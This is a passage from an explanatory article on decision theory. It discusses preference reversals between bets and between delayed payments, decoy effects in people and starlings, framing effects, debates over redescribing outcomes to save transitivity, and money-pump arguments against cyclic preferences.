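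To deal with both problems, Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose repeatedly between a bet and many different sure sums. They defined the bet's value as the sum at which a person would take the bet half the time. When they compared these values with direct choices between bets, the usual pattern largely disappeared, and the remaining reversals were few and small. Most people's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. When the same people named prices directly, they showed the usual pattern strongly. Relative to their choices, they overpriced all the bets, instead of overpricing one kind and underpricing the other.

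This supports the 1990 paper's main conclusion, at least for gambles. The second and third links in Dora's cycle come from her prices, and most people do not make the choices those prices imply.

### Why the $-bet gets the higher price

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. The P-bet needs little adjustment because it nearly always wins, but the $-bet needs a lot. People don't have this starting point when they choose between two bets.

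Their second experiment, which had 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. The larger the $-bet's prize was compared with the P-bet's, the more often people priced the $-bet higher, but this ratio had no effect on choices. The possible losses affected choices but not prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did. One participant in the third experiment said he had considered the odds when choosing, but the points he could win when bidding.

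People's uncertainty about what a bet is worth may also contribute. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that the $-bet leaves more room for a high price. Nobody could reasonably value the P-bet above $4, but someone unsure about the $-bet could name $6 or $8 without being obviously wrong.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues combined the two ideas in a model where choices follow a person's real ranking, prices contain random errors, and $-bets tend to be priced too high. A pricing error is more likely to reverse the order of two bets if the person values them about equally, and choices between such bets are usually slow. The model therefore predicts that choices involved in reversals take longer. In their first experiment, participants took longer to choose the P-bet when the choice was part of a reversal. The difference was less clear for unpredicted reversals, and was not significant when participants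 set prices against random offers.

In a second experiment, with 215 participants, some people ranked the bets in groups of six instead of pricing them. With ranking, predicted reversals fell so sharply that they became less common than unpredicted ones. The reversals that remained still involved slower choices. This suggests that error produces some reversals of both kinds, and that the pricing task makes predicted ones so common.

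Ranking would also remove the reversals of someone with a true cycle, since Dora would rank the P-bet above the $-bet if no sure sum were involved. But one group was told to rank the bets by their lowest selling prices, without writing the prices down. Someone with Dora's cycle should still have put the $-bet first. Predicted reversals fell sharply in this group too, which counts against a cycle unless people ignored the instruction.

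### Comparison complexity

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain the prices by how hard it is to compare each bet with money. In their model, two options are easier to compare when the difference in their value is large relative to how dissimilar they are. For bets, ease of comparison rises with the ratio

|EU(x) − EU(y)| / d(x, y).

EU is expected utility, and d is the area between the two bets' cumulative distributions, measured in utility. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one bet is at least as good as the other at every point in the distribution, so choosing between them involves no trade-off.

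Take a bet that pays w with probability p and otherwise nothing, and compare it with a smaller sure sum m. If each dollar is worth the same, the ratio is

|pw − m| / [p(w − m) + (1 − p)m].

In Shubatt and Yang's experiment, one $-bet offered a 19% chance of $23.50, and one P-bet offered a 94% chance of $4.75. Both pay about $4.47 on average, which is $1.47 more than a sure $3. But d is $6.33 for the $-bet and $1.83 for the P-bet. The table gives the resulting ratios, along with those for a comparison with a 12% chance of $24.

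| Bet | Compared with a sure $3 | Compared with a 12% chance of $24 |
|---|---|---|
| 19% chance of $23.50 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 94% chance of $4.75 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

When people can't tell how a bet compares with a list of prices, the model predicts that they will value it towards the middle of the list. A sensible list for the $-bet runs from $0 to $23.50, so its middle is far above the bet's average winnings, which pushes the price up. The P-bet is easy to compare with money, and the middle of its list is only about $2.38, so its price stays accurate or falls slightly. A direct choice between the two bets involves no list, so the model predicts no bias, though the choice may be noisy.

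The second column of the table also implies that the reversal should disappear if people value both bets in chances instead of dollars, by stating what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. The P-bet is then the hard one to compare, so its valuation should be pulled upwards. David Butler and Graham Loomes had reported in 2007 that reversals depend on the unit in this way.

Shubatt and Yang tested the prediction on 151 people, who chose between bets and also valued them either in dollars or in chances of winning $24. In most choices, people picked the P-bet. On average, they valued the $-bets more highly in dollars but the P-bets more highly in chances. They also reported 56% more uncertainty about $-bets than P-bets when valuing in dollars, and 16% less when valuing in chances.

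The change of unit removed the reversal from the averages, though some people may still have been inconsistent. This shows that a price in dollars is not a neutral measure of how people rank the bets. It does not show that chances are the correct unit, because in the model they introduce their own bias towards the P-bet, which happens to agree with most people's choices. The direct evidence against a cycle is still Loomes and Pogrebna's, because they observed the choices between bets and sure sums.

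### Delayed payments

The same reversal occurs with delayed payments. The larger-later payment corresponds to the $-bet and the smaller-sooner payment to the P-bet. People often choose the smaller-sooner payment but say the larger-later one is worth more cash today. Unlike Ben's reversal, this one does not require time to pass between the two answers.

Tversky and colleagues included delayed payments in their 1990 study, with hypothetical amounts such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, give the full counts. There were 296 predicted reversals, and in 104 of them the preset sum lay between the person's two prices. Those 104 divided as follows:

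- 57 (55%) came from overpricing the larger-later payment
- 12 (12%) came from underpricing the smaller-sooner one
- 19 (18%) came from both
- 16 (15%) were cycles.

Li and Loomes used the same pair of hypothetical payments, in pounds, but repeated every question four times. Participants chose between the two payments, and between each payment and eleven immediate sums from £400 to £1,400. They also stated each payment's present value directly, using a slider.

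The researchers inferred a second present value from the choices against cash. If someone took the cash in A of the 44 choices involving a payment, its value to them was

£1,450 − £25 × A.

Someone who always took £1,200 or more and never took £1,100 or less would take the cash 12 times, which gives £1,150.

Of the 102 people analysed, 70 chose the smaller-sooner payment at least three times out of four, and 20 chose the larger-later one that often. The table shows how many in each group valued the other payment more highly.

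| How Li and Loomes obtained the values | Of the 70 who mostly chose smaller-sooner | Of the 20 who mostly chose larger-later |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 47 | 1 |
| Inferred from choices against cash | 38 | 2 |
| Inferred, ignoring differences of £25 or less | 29 | 1 |

The last two rows do not depend on anyone's stated price. For each of the 38 people in the second row, some amount of cash lies between the two inferred values. By that measure, the person prefers the larger-later payment to the cash, the cash to the smaller-sooner payment, and the smaller-sooner payment to the larger-later one. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity.

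Error does not easily explain this. Far more people favoured the smaller-sooner payment in direct choices (70 against 20), but more had a higher inferred value for the larger-later one (62 against 37). As with the bets, if there were a shared ranking and people made mistakes less than half the time, both majorities should favour the same payment.

People also priced both payments above the values their choices implied, especially the larger-later one. On average, their choices implied values of £879 for the smaller-sooner payment and £892 for the larger-later one, but they stated prices of £1,245 and £1,500.

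### Why the two diagnoses differ

The 1990 test cannot detect this combination. It can show that someone overpriced the larger-later payment or underpriced the smaller-sooner one, but it has no category for overpricing both. When both prices are too high, it also checks for cycles in the wrong place.

Li and Loomes illustrate this with someone who usually chooses the smaller-sooner payment over the larger-later one. In choices against cash, this person values the smaller-sooner payment at £875 and the larger-later one at £925, but states prices of £1,150 and £1,250. The 1990 test includes this person only if X falls between the stated prices, say at £1,200. They take £1,200 over either payment, so they are classified as overpricing the larger-later one. If X were £900, they would choose the larger-later payment over the cash and the cash over the smaller-sooner payment, completing a cycle.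 The test would discard that answer because £900 is not between the stated prices.

The test also leaves out 192 of the 296 reversals, and the sums the researchers happened to choose determine which ones. The 15% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of reversals that involve cycles.

But the method is only part of the explanation. Loomes and Pogrebna used much the same approach with gambles and found few cycles, so choices between delayed payments may be less transitive than choices between gambles. The cycles that Li and Loomes found run in the same direction as Carla's, so discounting that depends on the interval between two payments could produce them. Other researchers, including Regenwetter's group, found little intransitivity in repeated choices between dated payments, but a cycle of this kind can appear only if the middle option falls within a narrow range. Li and Loomes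 tried eleven sums of cash, which gave them a better chance of finding one in that range.

Shubatt and Yang again found a reversal that depends on whether people value payments in money or in time. Their 152 participants mostly chose payments like $8.25 in 30 days over payments like $27 in 750 days, but on average gave the later payments higher cash values. When participants instead stated the delay at which $27.50 would be as good as each payment, their average valuations favoured the earlier payments. People who felt less certain about their cash valuations reversed more often.

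This supports a role for valuation but does not explain why choices against cash were intransitive, because the model predicts no bias in isolated choices between two options. Li and Loomes's participants may have remembered the other sums they had seen and been drawn towards the middle of the range, which was £900, close to the average inferred value of both payments. But Li and Loomes had chosen the range after a pilot study to cover most people's values, so the averages might have fallen near the middle anyway. Their experiment also used only one pair of payments, so it cannot show how common such cycles are for other amounts and delays.

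To use a word like "overpricing" is to treat choices as the standard, and Li and Loomes question whether choices should be. The average values inferred from choices imply annual discount rates of 49% for the smaller-sooner payment and 23% for the larger-later one. The stated prices imply 18% and 11%, which are closer to the rates found in ordinary economic activity. People may discount too heavily when they choose, and the prices they state may be nearer to what the payments are worth to them.

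## Choices that depend on context, and how finely options may be described

Dora's two answers conflicted because choosing and pricing are different tasks. Choices can also conflict when the task stays the same but something else changes, such as the other options on offer, the wording, or how hungry the chooser is. Even if someone has an ordinary ranking in each context, their choices from several contexts could form a cycle when combined.

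### A decoy on the menu

Suppose Ana is struggling to choose between an excellent restaurant twenty minutes away and an average one five minutes away. Then another average restaurant opens ten minutes away. She has no reason to go there, since it is further than the first average restaurant and no better. But it is not clearly worse than the excellent restaurant, because it is closer. Psychologists call an option a decoy when it is clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other.

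In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked people to choose among products such as cars, beers and restaurants, with and without a decoy. They found that adding a decoy that was clearly worse than one option could raise the share of people who chose that option. In Ana's case, the new restaurant would make the average one nearby more attractive.

This violates a condition called regularity, which Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use as a test of rationality. Write P(x; x, y) for the probability of choosing x when only x and y are on offer, and let d be the decoy. Regularity requires

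P(x; x, y) ≥ P(x; x, y, d).

Changing rankings alone cannot violate this condition, because anyone who ranks x above both y and d also ranks x above y, and so would choose x from the pair as well as from all three. The adviser whose favourite meeting place depends on the weekday would satisfy the condition, as long as students offered her both menus equally often on each day. A decoy effect therefore means that the menu affects people's rankings or their mistakes.

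A decoy effect is not a cycle, because Ana could have one consistent ranking when there are two restaurants and a different one when there are three. But an experimenter who tests three options in pairs uses three different menus, so a ranking that depends on the menu can also produce a cycle in the choices.

### What hungry starlings choose

Researchers have reported decoy effects in animals too. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that training might explain these effects. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, and one that trains with richer options will have eaten more by the time it chooses.

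They trained European starlings to peck coloured keys for food that arrived after a delay. Each trial ended with a pause of 60 seconds.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, counting the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger meal | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quicker meal | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.9 |

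The slow decoy is as big as the larger meal but takes twice as long, so by the usual account it should make the larger meal more attractive. It also widens the gap between the shortest and longest delays from 6 seconds to 16, which could make the quicker meal's 6-second advantage seem less important. The small decoy should favour the quicker meal in the same way. But the slow decoy also supplies four times as much food per minute as the small one, counting the pause.

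In one experiment, ten birds chose between the larger and quicker meals with no decoy. Instead, the researchers gave them free food, matching what they would have eaten by taking one decoy or the other a quarter of the time. The birds favoured the larger meal overall, and more strongly when they had received less free food, so hunger alone was enough to change the strength of their preference.

In the main experiment, two groups of six birds trained with each decoy in turn. The researchers let one group's food intake differ between the two decoys and gave the other group extra food to equalize its intake. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect.

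| Comparison | Group whose intake differed | Group with equal intake |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between the two meals, after training with each decoy | Stronger preference for the larger meal with the small decoy (p = 0.06) | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |
| Two-option choices under one decoy, three-option choices under the other | One significant violation of regularity (p = 0.049) | No violation |
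| Two-option and three-option choices under the same decoy | No violation | No violation |

The comparison under the same decoy separates the effect of hunger from the effect of the options on offer, because a bird had eaten the same amount whether or not the decoy was available. The decoy's presence had no detectable effect in either group. In the group with unequal intake, the difference was also in the opposite direction from an ordinary decoy effect. The small decoy would have been expected to favour the quicker meal, but the birds that trained with it chose the larger meal more often.

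Each group had six birds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest decoy effect, and two of the p-values are borderline. The case for hunger as the explanation depends on the whole pattern of results, including the difference that free food made without any decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a hungry bird chooses the leaner meal less often because each extra unit of food is worth more to it.

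They apply the same reasoning to an earlier experiment in which grey jays seemed to choose irrationally. Jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and three were less willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward than jays that had only been offered one raisin at a time. But the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each, compared with about 25 each for the second, so the first group may have had less need to take the risk.

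A change of state can also produce a complete preference cycle. In an example from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, a woman prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. She could have a consistent ranking at each of these times.

Context can affect preferences even when differences in hunger do not explain the effect. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) adjusted the pauses between trials so that food arrived at the same rate in two training contexts. One context offered option A after 5 seconds and B after 10, and the other offered C after 10 seconds and D after 20. B and C gave the same food after the same delay, but when seven birds later chose between them, they took C, the better option in its training context, about 70% of the time over B, the worse option in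 its own. The birds also preferred A to C, so their choices fitted the ranking A ≻ C ≻ B. Training context had affected that ranking without making it circular.

A change of state can also make choices less reliable. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets pairs of foods when they were sated, moderately fed and hungry. About 16% of triples were circular when the monkeys were sated, 15% when moderately fed and 5% when hungry. Each monkey's favourite foods stayed much the same, so the well-fed monkeys were probably choosing less carefully. However, with only 20 choices per condition, a small change in their rankings could have gone unnoticed.

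### Two descriptions of one disease

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of wording. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between these programmes:

- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

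A second group read the same story but chose between these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

In the first group, 72% chose A, and in the second, 78% chose D. If 200 of the 600 people survive, then 400 die, so A and C seem to be the same programme, and so do B and D. Each participant saw only one version, but if the groups were alike, at least half of the participants (72% minus the 22% who chose C) would have chosen the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second.

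Choices like these would not form a preference cycle even if one person made both, just as a reversal between soup and salad would not. Either the person's ranking changed with the wording, or at least one answer did not express it. This assumes that the two versions describe the same programmes.

### Writing the context into the outcome

Philosophers and economists disagree about how finely to describe the options people choose between. A rule for individuating outcomes determines when two descriptions count as the same outcome. A theorist who adopts a finer rule can often turn an apparent inconsistency into a consistent ranking of more outcomes.

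In an example Amartya Sen gave in 1993, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. The guest therefore chooses an apple from the larger menu but turns it down when the menu shrinks. This violates the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from one menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The choices of anyone who simply picks the highest-ranked option satisfy this property.

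Politeness can also produce a circle. In a version that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses, a friend offers you one of two desserts and will eat the other herself. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices make the cycle

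big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple.

Taking the big apple is greedy if your friend gets a small apple, but not if she gets an orange. If we count these as two outcomes, your preferences don't form a cycle: you rank the big apple without greed first, then the orange, then the small apple, and then the big apple with greed.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) points out that a menu can also affect choice by providing information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would refuse if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest would have learned something about the host. Here the finer description concerns what sort of house the tea is served in, and a guest who already knew this would have refused both times.

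John Broome's traveller, Maurice, has a more complicated reason. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out the case. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. (He thinks of going to Rome instead as cultured, not cowardly.) His preferences seem to form the cycle

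home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

If staying at home without cowardice and staying at home as a coward are different outcomes, he has the consistent ranking

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home as a coward.

The same treatment works for hunger. If lamb eaten when hungry and lamb eaten just after dinner count as different outcomes, the diner in Schuck-Paim and colleagues' example has no cycle. Whether to call her change of mind a preference shift also depends on the description, because her ranking may never have changed if the description includes her hunger.

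### Why unlimited redescription makes transitivity empty

Broome saw that this strategy works too well. His objection, which Filipović and Mamou both reconstruct, runs as follows, where A(B) means "A when the alternative is B".

1. A cycle such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A requires the same outcome to appear in more than one comparison.
2. An option always differs from one comparison to another in at least one way, because the person turns down, or takes, a different alternative.
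3. Any difference is enough to make two outcomes.
4. The three preferences are therefore A(B) ≻ B(A), B(C) ≻ C(B) and C(A) ≻ A(C). They involve six outcomes, each of which appears only once, so they cannot join up into a cycle.
5. The same relabelling works for any set of choices between pairs, so no such set can violate transitivity.
6. A requirement that no set of choices can violate does not constrain anyone's choices.

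Filipović illustrates the problem with an investor called Herb, who cares only about his return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about particular pairings. His preferences look plainly irrational, but he is as consistent as Maurice if Fiat when the alternative is Renault counts as a different option from Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. Similarly, someone who reverses a choice between soup and salad could distinguish soup on Monday from soup on Thursday.

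Transitivity would still apply to the finer outcomes, so Maurice's new ranking implies that he prefers home(Rome) to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is the alternative, staying at home becomes home(mountaineering). Gustafsson calls preferences like this "non-practical". If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, transitivity constrains only preferences that no choice could reveal.

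The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is the weak one. To reject that premise, we need a rule that separates Maurice's distinction from Herb's.

### Two principles of individuation

Under Broome's principle of individuation by justifiers, two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice can be a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly. A difference in the alternative on offer is not a justifier in itself, so Herb's two Fiat outcomes count as the same, and his preferences form a cycle.

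Broome also considered allowing every distinction but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a justifier. This leads to the same verdict. Herb may then separate Fiat(Renault) from Fiat(Volkswagen), but he must be indifferent between them. His preferences become

Fiat(Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat(Volkswagen) ~ Fiat(Renault),

which violates transitivity.

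Gustafsson instead proposes the principle of individuation by rational indifference, which counts two outcomes as the same if and only if a rational person must be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. This resembles Broome's principle stated in reverse, and the two nearly always agree. They differ when there is what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, where a rational person must neither prefer one outcome to the other nor be indifferent between them.

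| What a rational person's attitude to two outcomes can be | Broome's principle | Gustafsson's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Only indifference | Same outcome | Same outcome |
| A preference, among other attitudes | Different outcomes | Different outcomes |
| Only a preferential gap | Same outcome | Different outcomes |

In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a man can either care for his mother or leave to fight for his country. If these options are so unlike that no rational person could prefer one to the other or value them equally, Broome's principle would count them as the same outcome. Gustafsson's principle avoids this absurd result. People who think a rational person may always have some preference between such different options will see no practical difference between the two principles.

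Gustafsson also considers an objection to his principle. Someone who cannot taste the difference one lump of sugar makes in their coffee should arguably be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but may prefer one lump to three or three to one. The principle would then make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one different from three. This is impossible if "the same" means identical. He replies that the drinker can tell the cups with one and two lumps apart indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

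### Testing the principles on the apple and the traveller

The polite guest's two choices are consistent under both principles. A rational person may prefer taking an apple when others remain to taking the last one, because taking the last one is rude. The two outcomes are therefore different.

Maurice passes for a similar reason, but Gustafsson also concludes from his case that a rational person may care about the cowardice, not the rejected alternative as such. Maurice must therefore be indifferent between home(Rome) and staying at home without being a coward, and these count as the same outcome. Unlike home(Rome), staying at home without being a coward can be an alternative to mountaineering. Suppose Maurice has just returned from a harder climb, so nobody could think him a coward for missing this one. If he still prefers mountaineering to home, while preferring home to Rome and Rome to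 mountaineering, he has a preference cycle that appealing to cowardice cannot remove.

The dessert example allows the same test. If your friend likes small apples best, taking the big one is no longer greedy. Someone motivated by politeness should now take the big one, and if they still take the small one, their choice needs another explanation. So transitivity still rules out some patterns of choice under these principles, because an experimenter can remove the feature that is supposed to matter and see whether the cycle remains.

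These principles are harder to apply when it is unclear what a rational person may care about. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice no longer worries about cowardice. He would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a mountaineering trip. Feeling silly is a justifier only if it makes the outcome worse. Filipović argues that we cannot say whether it does without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings at home as different, which is what the principle was supposed to settle. And if silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings should not. Gustafsson's principle has the same difficulty, since it also depends on knowing when a rational person must be indifferent.

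Baccelli and Mongin attribute part of the problem to two senses of the word "rational". A preference is rational in the thin sense if it fits with the person's other preferences and beliefs. The thick sense also requires the person's desires to be justified. The polite guest is rational in the thin sense if we assume they want to be polite, but in the thick sense we must also ask whether politeness is appropriate at this dinner. Herb seems to be rational in the thin sense after all, because his feelings about pairings make his choices fit together. We can still call him irrational in the thick sense, but only by judging what people should want.

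That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks, as followers of David Hume do, that preferences can be irrational only in combination. Broome argues that moderate Humeans must either give up this view or accept that people may have any pattern of practical preferences. Mamou rejects this dilemma. He argues that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the person, and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. This protects the formal theory, but someone still has to decide whether Herb's description of his options is acceptable.

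James Dreier suggested asking the person. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences were circular, and does not care about how staying at home compares with mountaineering in particular, a philosopher cannot make those preferences rational by bringing up cowardice. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers home(Rome) to mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test checks the wrong comparison for some people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same three preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because visiting Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may still prefer mountaineering to home(Rome) and so fail the test, although her preferences seem just as reasonable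 as Maurice's. The test could be extended to every option in every pairing, but she would then have to consider many impossible choices.

Baccelli and Mongin also think the person's actual preferences are the best guide, and that Broome's principle can serve as a substitute when nobody can collect the evidence. But they doubt that asking people will always work, because people may not understand the theorist's more finely described outcomes. Even someone who understands what politeness requires may not care about it when choosing.

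### Can a change of wording be a reason?

The disease problem differs from the apple and traveller examples. If "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same result, only the wording has changed, which cannot justify a change of preference, whereas taking the last apple really is ruder than taking one of two. The two descriptions are then one outcome under either principle, and anyone who switches from the certain programme to the gamble when the wording changes is inconsistent.

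José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that framing effects can be rational. In one of his examples, from Greek legend, King Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, and thinks they can be rational because each description of the act draws attention to different reasons.

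Agamemnon's example differs from Maurice's because his act is obedient and murderous in both comparisons, however he describes it, whereas staying at home is cowardly in only one of Maurice's choices. Both of Agamemnon's reasons therefore apply to both comparisons. The conflict between them explains why he is torn, but it does not show that he may rank the act both above and below the alternative. His preferences might instead be partial, such as "obedience is better than failure, other things being equal". These do not conflict, but they do not by themselves determine what he should do.

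Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, defend something close to this. They argue that requiring people to choose the same way under every description presupposes that their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options they rank one above the other or are indifferent. If Agamemnon has no settled ranking of sacrifice against failure, a description might tip him one way without contradicting any preference he already has. The same could be true of someone who has never decided how to weigh 200 certain survivors against a one-third chance of saving everyone. In that case, giving different answers to the two versions of the disease problem would not show that the person has conflicting rankings.

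Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds Bermúdez's case unconvincing for another reason. Researchers usually assume, sometimes wrongly, that their two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader who takes it to mean that at least 200 people will survive has good reason to prefer it to "400 people will die". The two groups would then have ranked different programmes, and we could learn nothing from their choices about whether wording makes people irrational.

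Descriptions also carry information about the person who gives them. Someone who calls a glass half empty may be hinting that it used to be full. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) think that Bermúdez neglects this social side, and that ordinary principles of conversation best explain many framing effects. If so, these effects resemble Sen's invitation to tea, where the guest learned something about the host from the menu.

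Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, goes further than Bermúdez and argues that people may have reasons, including moral ones, for switching even in standard experiments such as the disease problem. For example, a person might think that saving someone and letting someone die differ in moral importance. But if the two versions describe the same programmes, each programme saves some people and lets others die under either wording, so this reason has the same problem as Agamemnon's. The reason could justify a switch only if the wording changed what a participant thought the programmes involved, and then the options would not be the same.

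### Does redescription explain anything?

Baccelli and Mongin argue more generally that even a reasonable finer description often protects a requirement only by making it irrelevant to the case. They recommend developing each redescription into a full theory of choice and then checking what that theory implies.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura modify the contraction property to account for politeness. In their theory, a social norm forbids some of the options on each menu, and the property has to hold only for options that the norm permits. The norm lets the guest take either apple when there are two in the basket, but forbids taking the last one. The modified property therefore does not apply to the last apple, and the guest's refusal is consistent.

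Baccelli and Mongin object that the property is satisfied here only because it does not apply to the guest's choices. They want rationality, together with the guest's other preferences, to imply the polite choice, not merely allow it. That may be asking too much, since the wish to be polite already explains the refusal. The modified property still rules out other choices. A guest who takes the red apple from a basket of three should take it again if one of the other two is removed, because neither remaining apple is the last one. The theory exempts only the cases that politeness covers, unlike a rule that lets every difference count.

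Redescription works less well for the Allais paradox, a 1953 problem about risk. A person draws one ball at random from an urn of 100, and the table shows the prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

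Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore any event in which both options pay the same. The two choices differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those balls pay the same whichever option is taken.

One redescription adds regret to winning nothing in the first choice, because the person could have had 100 million for certain. Baccelli and Mongin work out what regret would imply if people compare what they get with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. If u is the utility of a prize, the safe option causes a regret of u(500) − u(100) with balls 1 to 10, and the risky option causes a regret of u(100) − u(0) with ball 11. The other balls cause no regret. These amounts are the same in both choices, so a person who wants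 to avoid regret should choose safely both times or take the risk both times.

A disappointed person, by contrast, compares the prize with what the same option might have paid on a different ball. A theory based on this comparison can reproduce both of Allais's choices, but it violates the sure-thing principle, because the prizes for balls 12 to 100 affect how bad it feels to win nothing on ball 11. Neither theory explains the choices while keeping the principle.

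Whether the two theories keep the principle depends on what counts as keeping it. Both treat the feeling as an addition to the value of a sum of money, and Baccelli and Mongin test the principle on the sums of money. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function, so that "nothing, with disappointment" could have its own utility. He grants that for some purposes it may be more convenient to assign utility only to material goods and change the rule instead. His approach needs independent constraints on outcomes, or the emptiness objection applies again.

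Filipović proposes to stop redescribing outcomes. Maurice's preferences would then be intransitive but still rational, because transitivity would be required only in some areas of life. It could apply to Herb, whose only aim is a good return, but not to someone who weighs boredom, fear and self-respect when choosing a holiday. The proposal avoids having to decide which differences make outcomes distinct, but it requires a way to decide where transitivity applies. The reasons for exempting Maurice and not Herb would probably be much the same as those Broome and Gustafsson need.

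## Exploiting an agent whose cyclic preferences stay constant

Suppose someone has a preference cycle that no acceptable redescription removes, and keeps the same preferences throughout. How much they can lose depends on how they think about their later choices.

The professor with the dean's three contracts (A for a full professorship, B for an associate one and C for an assistant one) is such a person. To simplify the dean's scheme, let him charge for only one trade. Write A− for contract A after a payment of $20, and suppose the payment is small enough that the professor still prefers A− to B. The preferences are then

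A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and also C ≻ A−.

### Three trades

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out the standard money pump in this form. The professor holds contract A, and the dean makes up to three offers:

1. Trade A for C.
2. If the professor accepts, trade C for B.
3. If the professor accepts again, trade B for A−.

A refusal ends the series. As in the original story, a myopic professor accepts all three offers. The professor ends up with A− but could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

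A naive professor makes a plan first, but with cyclic preferences there is no best outcome to plan for. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if the person prefers some other option both to that option and to everything that option beats. The rule excludes A−, because the professor prefers A to A− and also to B, the only option that A− beats. The other three options remain, so the professor may plan to accept two trades and stop at B. But once they hold B, the third offer is a choice between B and A−, and they take A− because they prefer it to B.

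A sophisticated professor who knows the whole series in advance can use backward induction. This means predicting the last choice first, then using that prediction to make the choice before it, and so on back to the start.

- At the third offer, the professor would prefer A− to B and accept.
- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A−, and refusing would leave them with C. They prefer C, so they would refuse.
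- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C, and refusing leaves them with A. They prefer C, so they accept.

The sophisticated professor trades once, gets C and pays nothing. If the dean charged for every trade, the professor would pay once, for a contract they prefer to the original. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz gives a general reason why this kind of pump fails. Refusing the first offer guarantees A. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts where accepting will lead, so they accept only if they prefer that outcome to A.

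Philosophers therefore saw foresight as a serious objection to the money-pump argument. If the pump works only because the dean knows more than the professor, it does not show that anything is wrong with the professor's preferences, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader.

### A dean who repeats his offers

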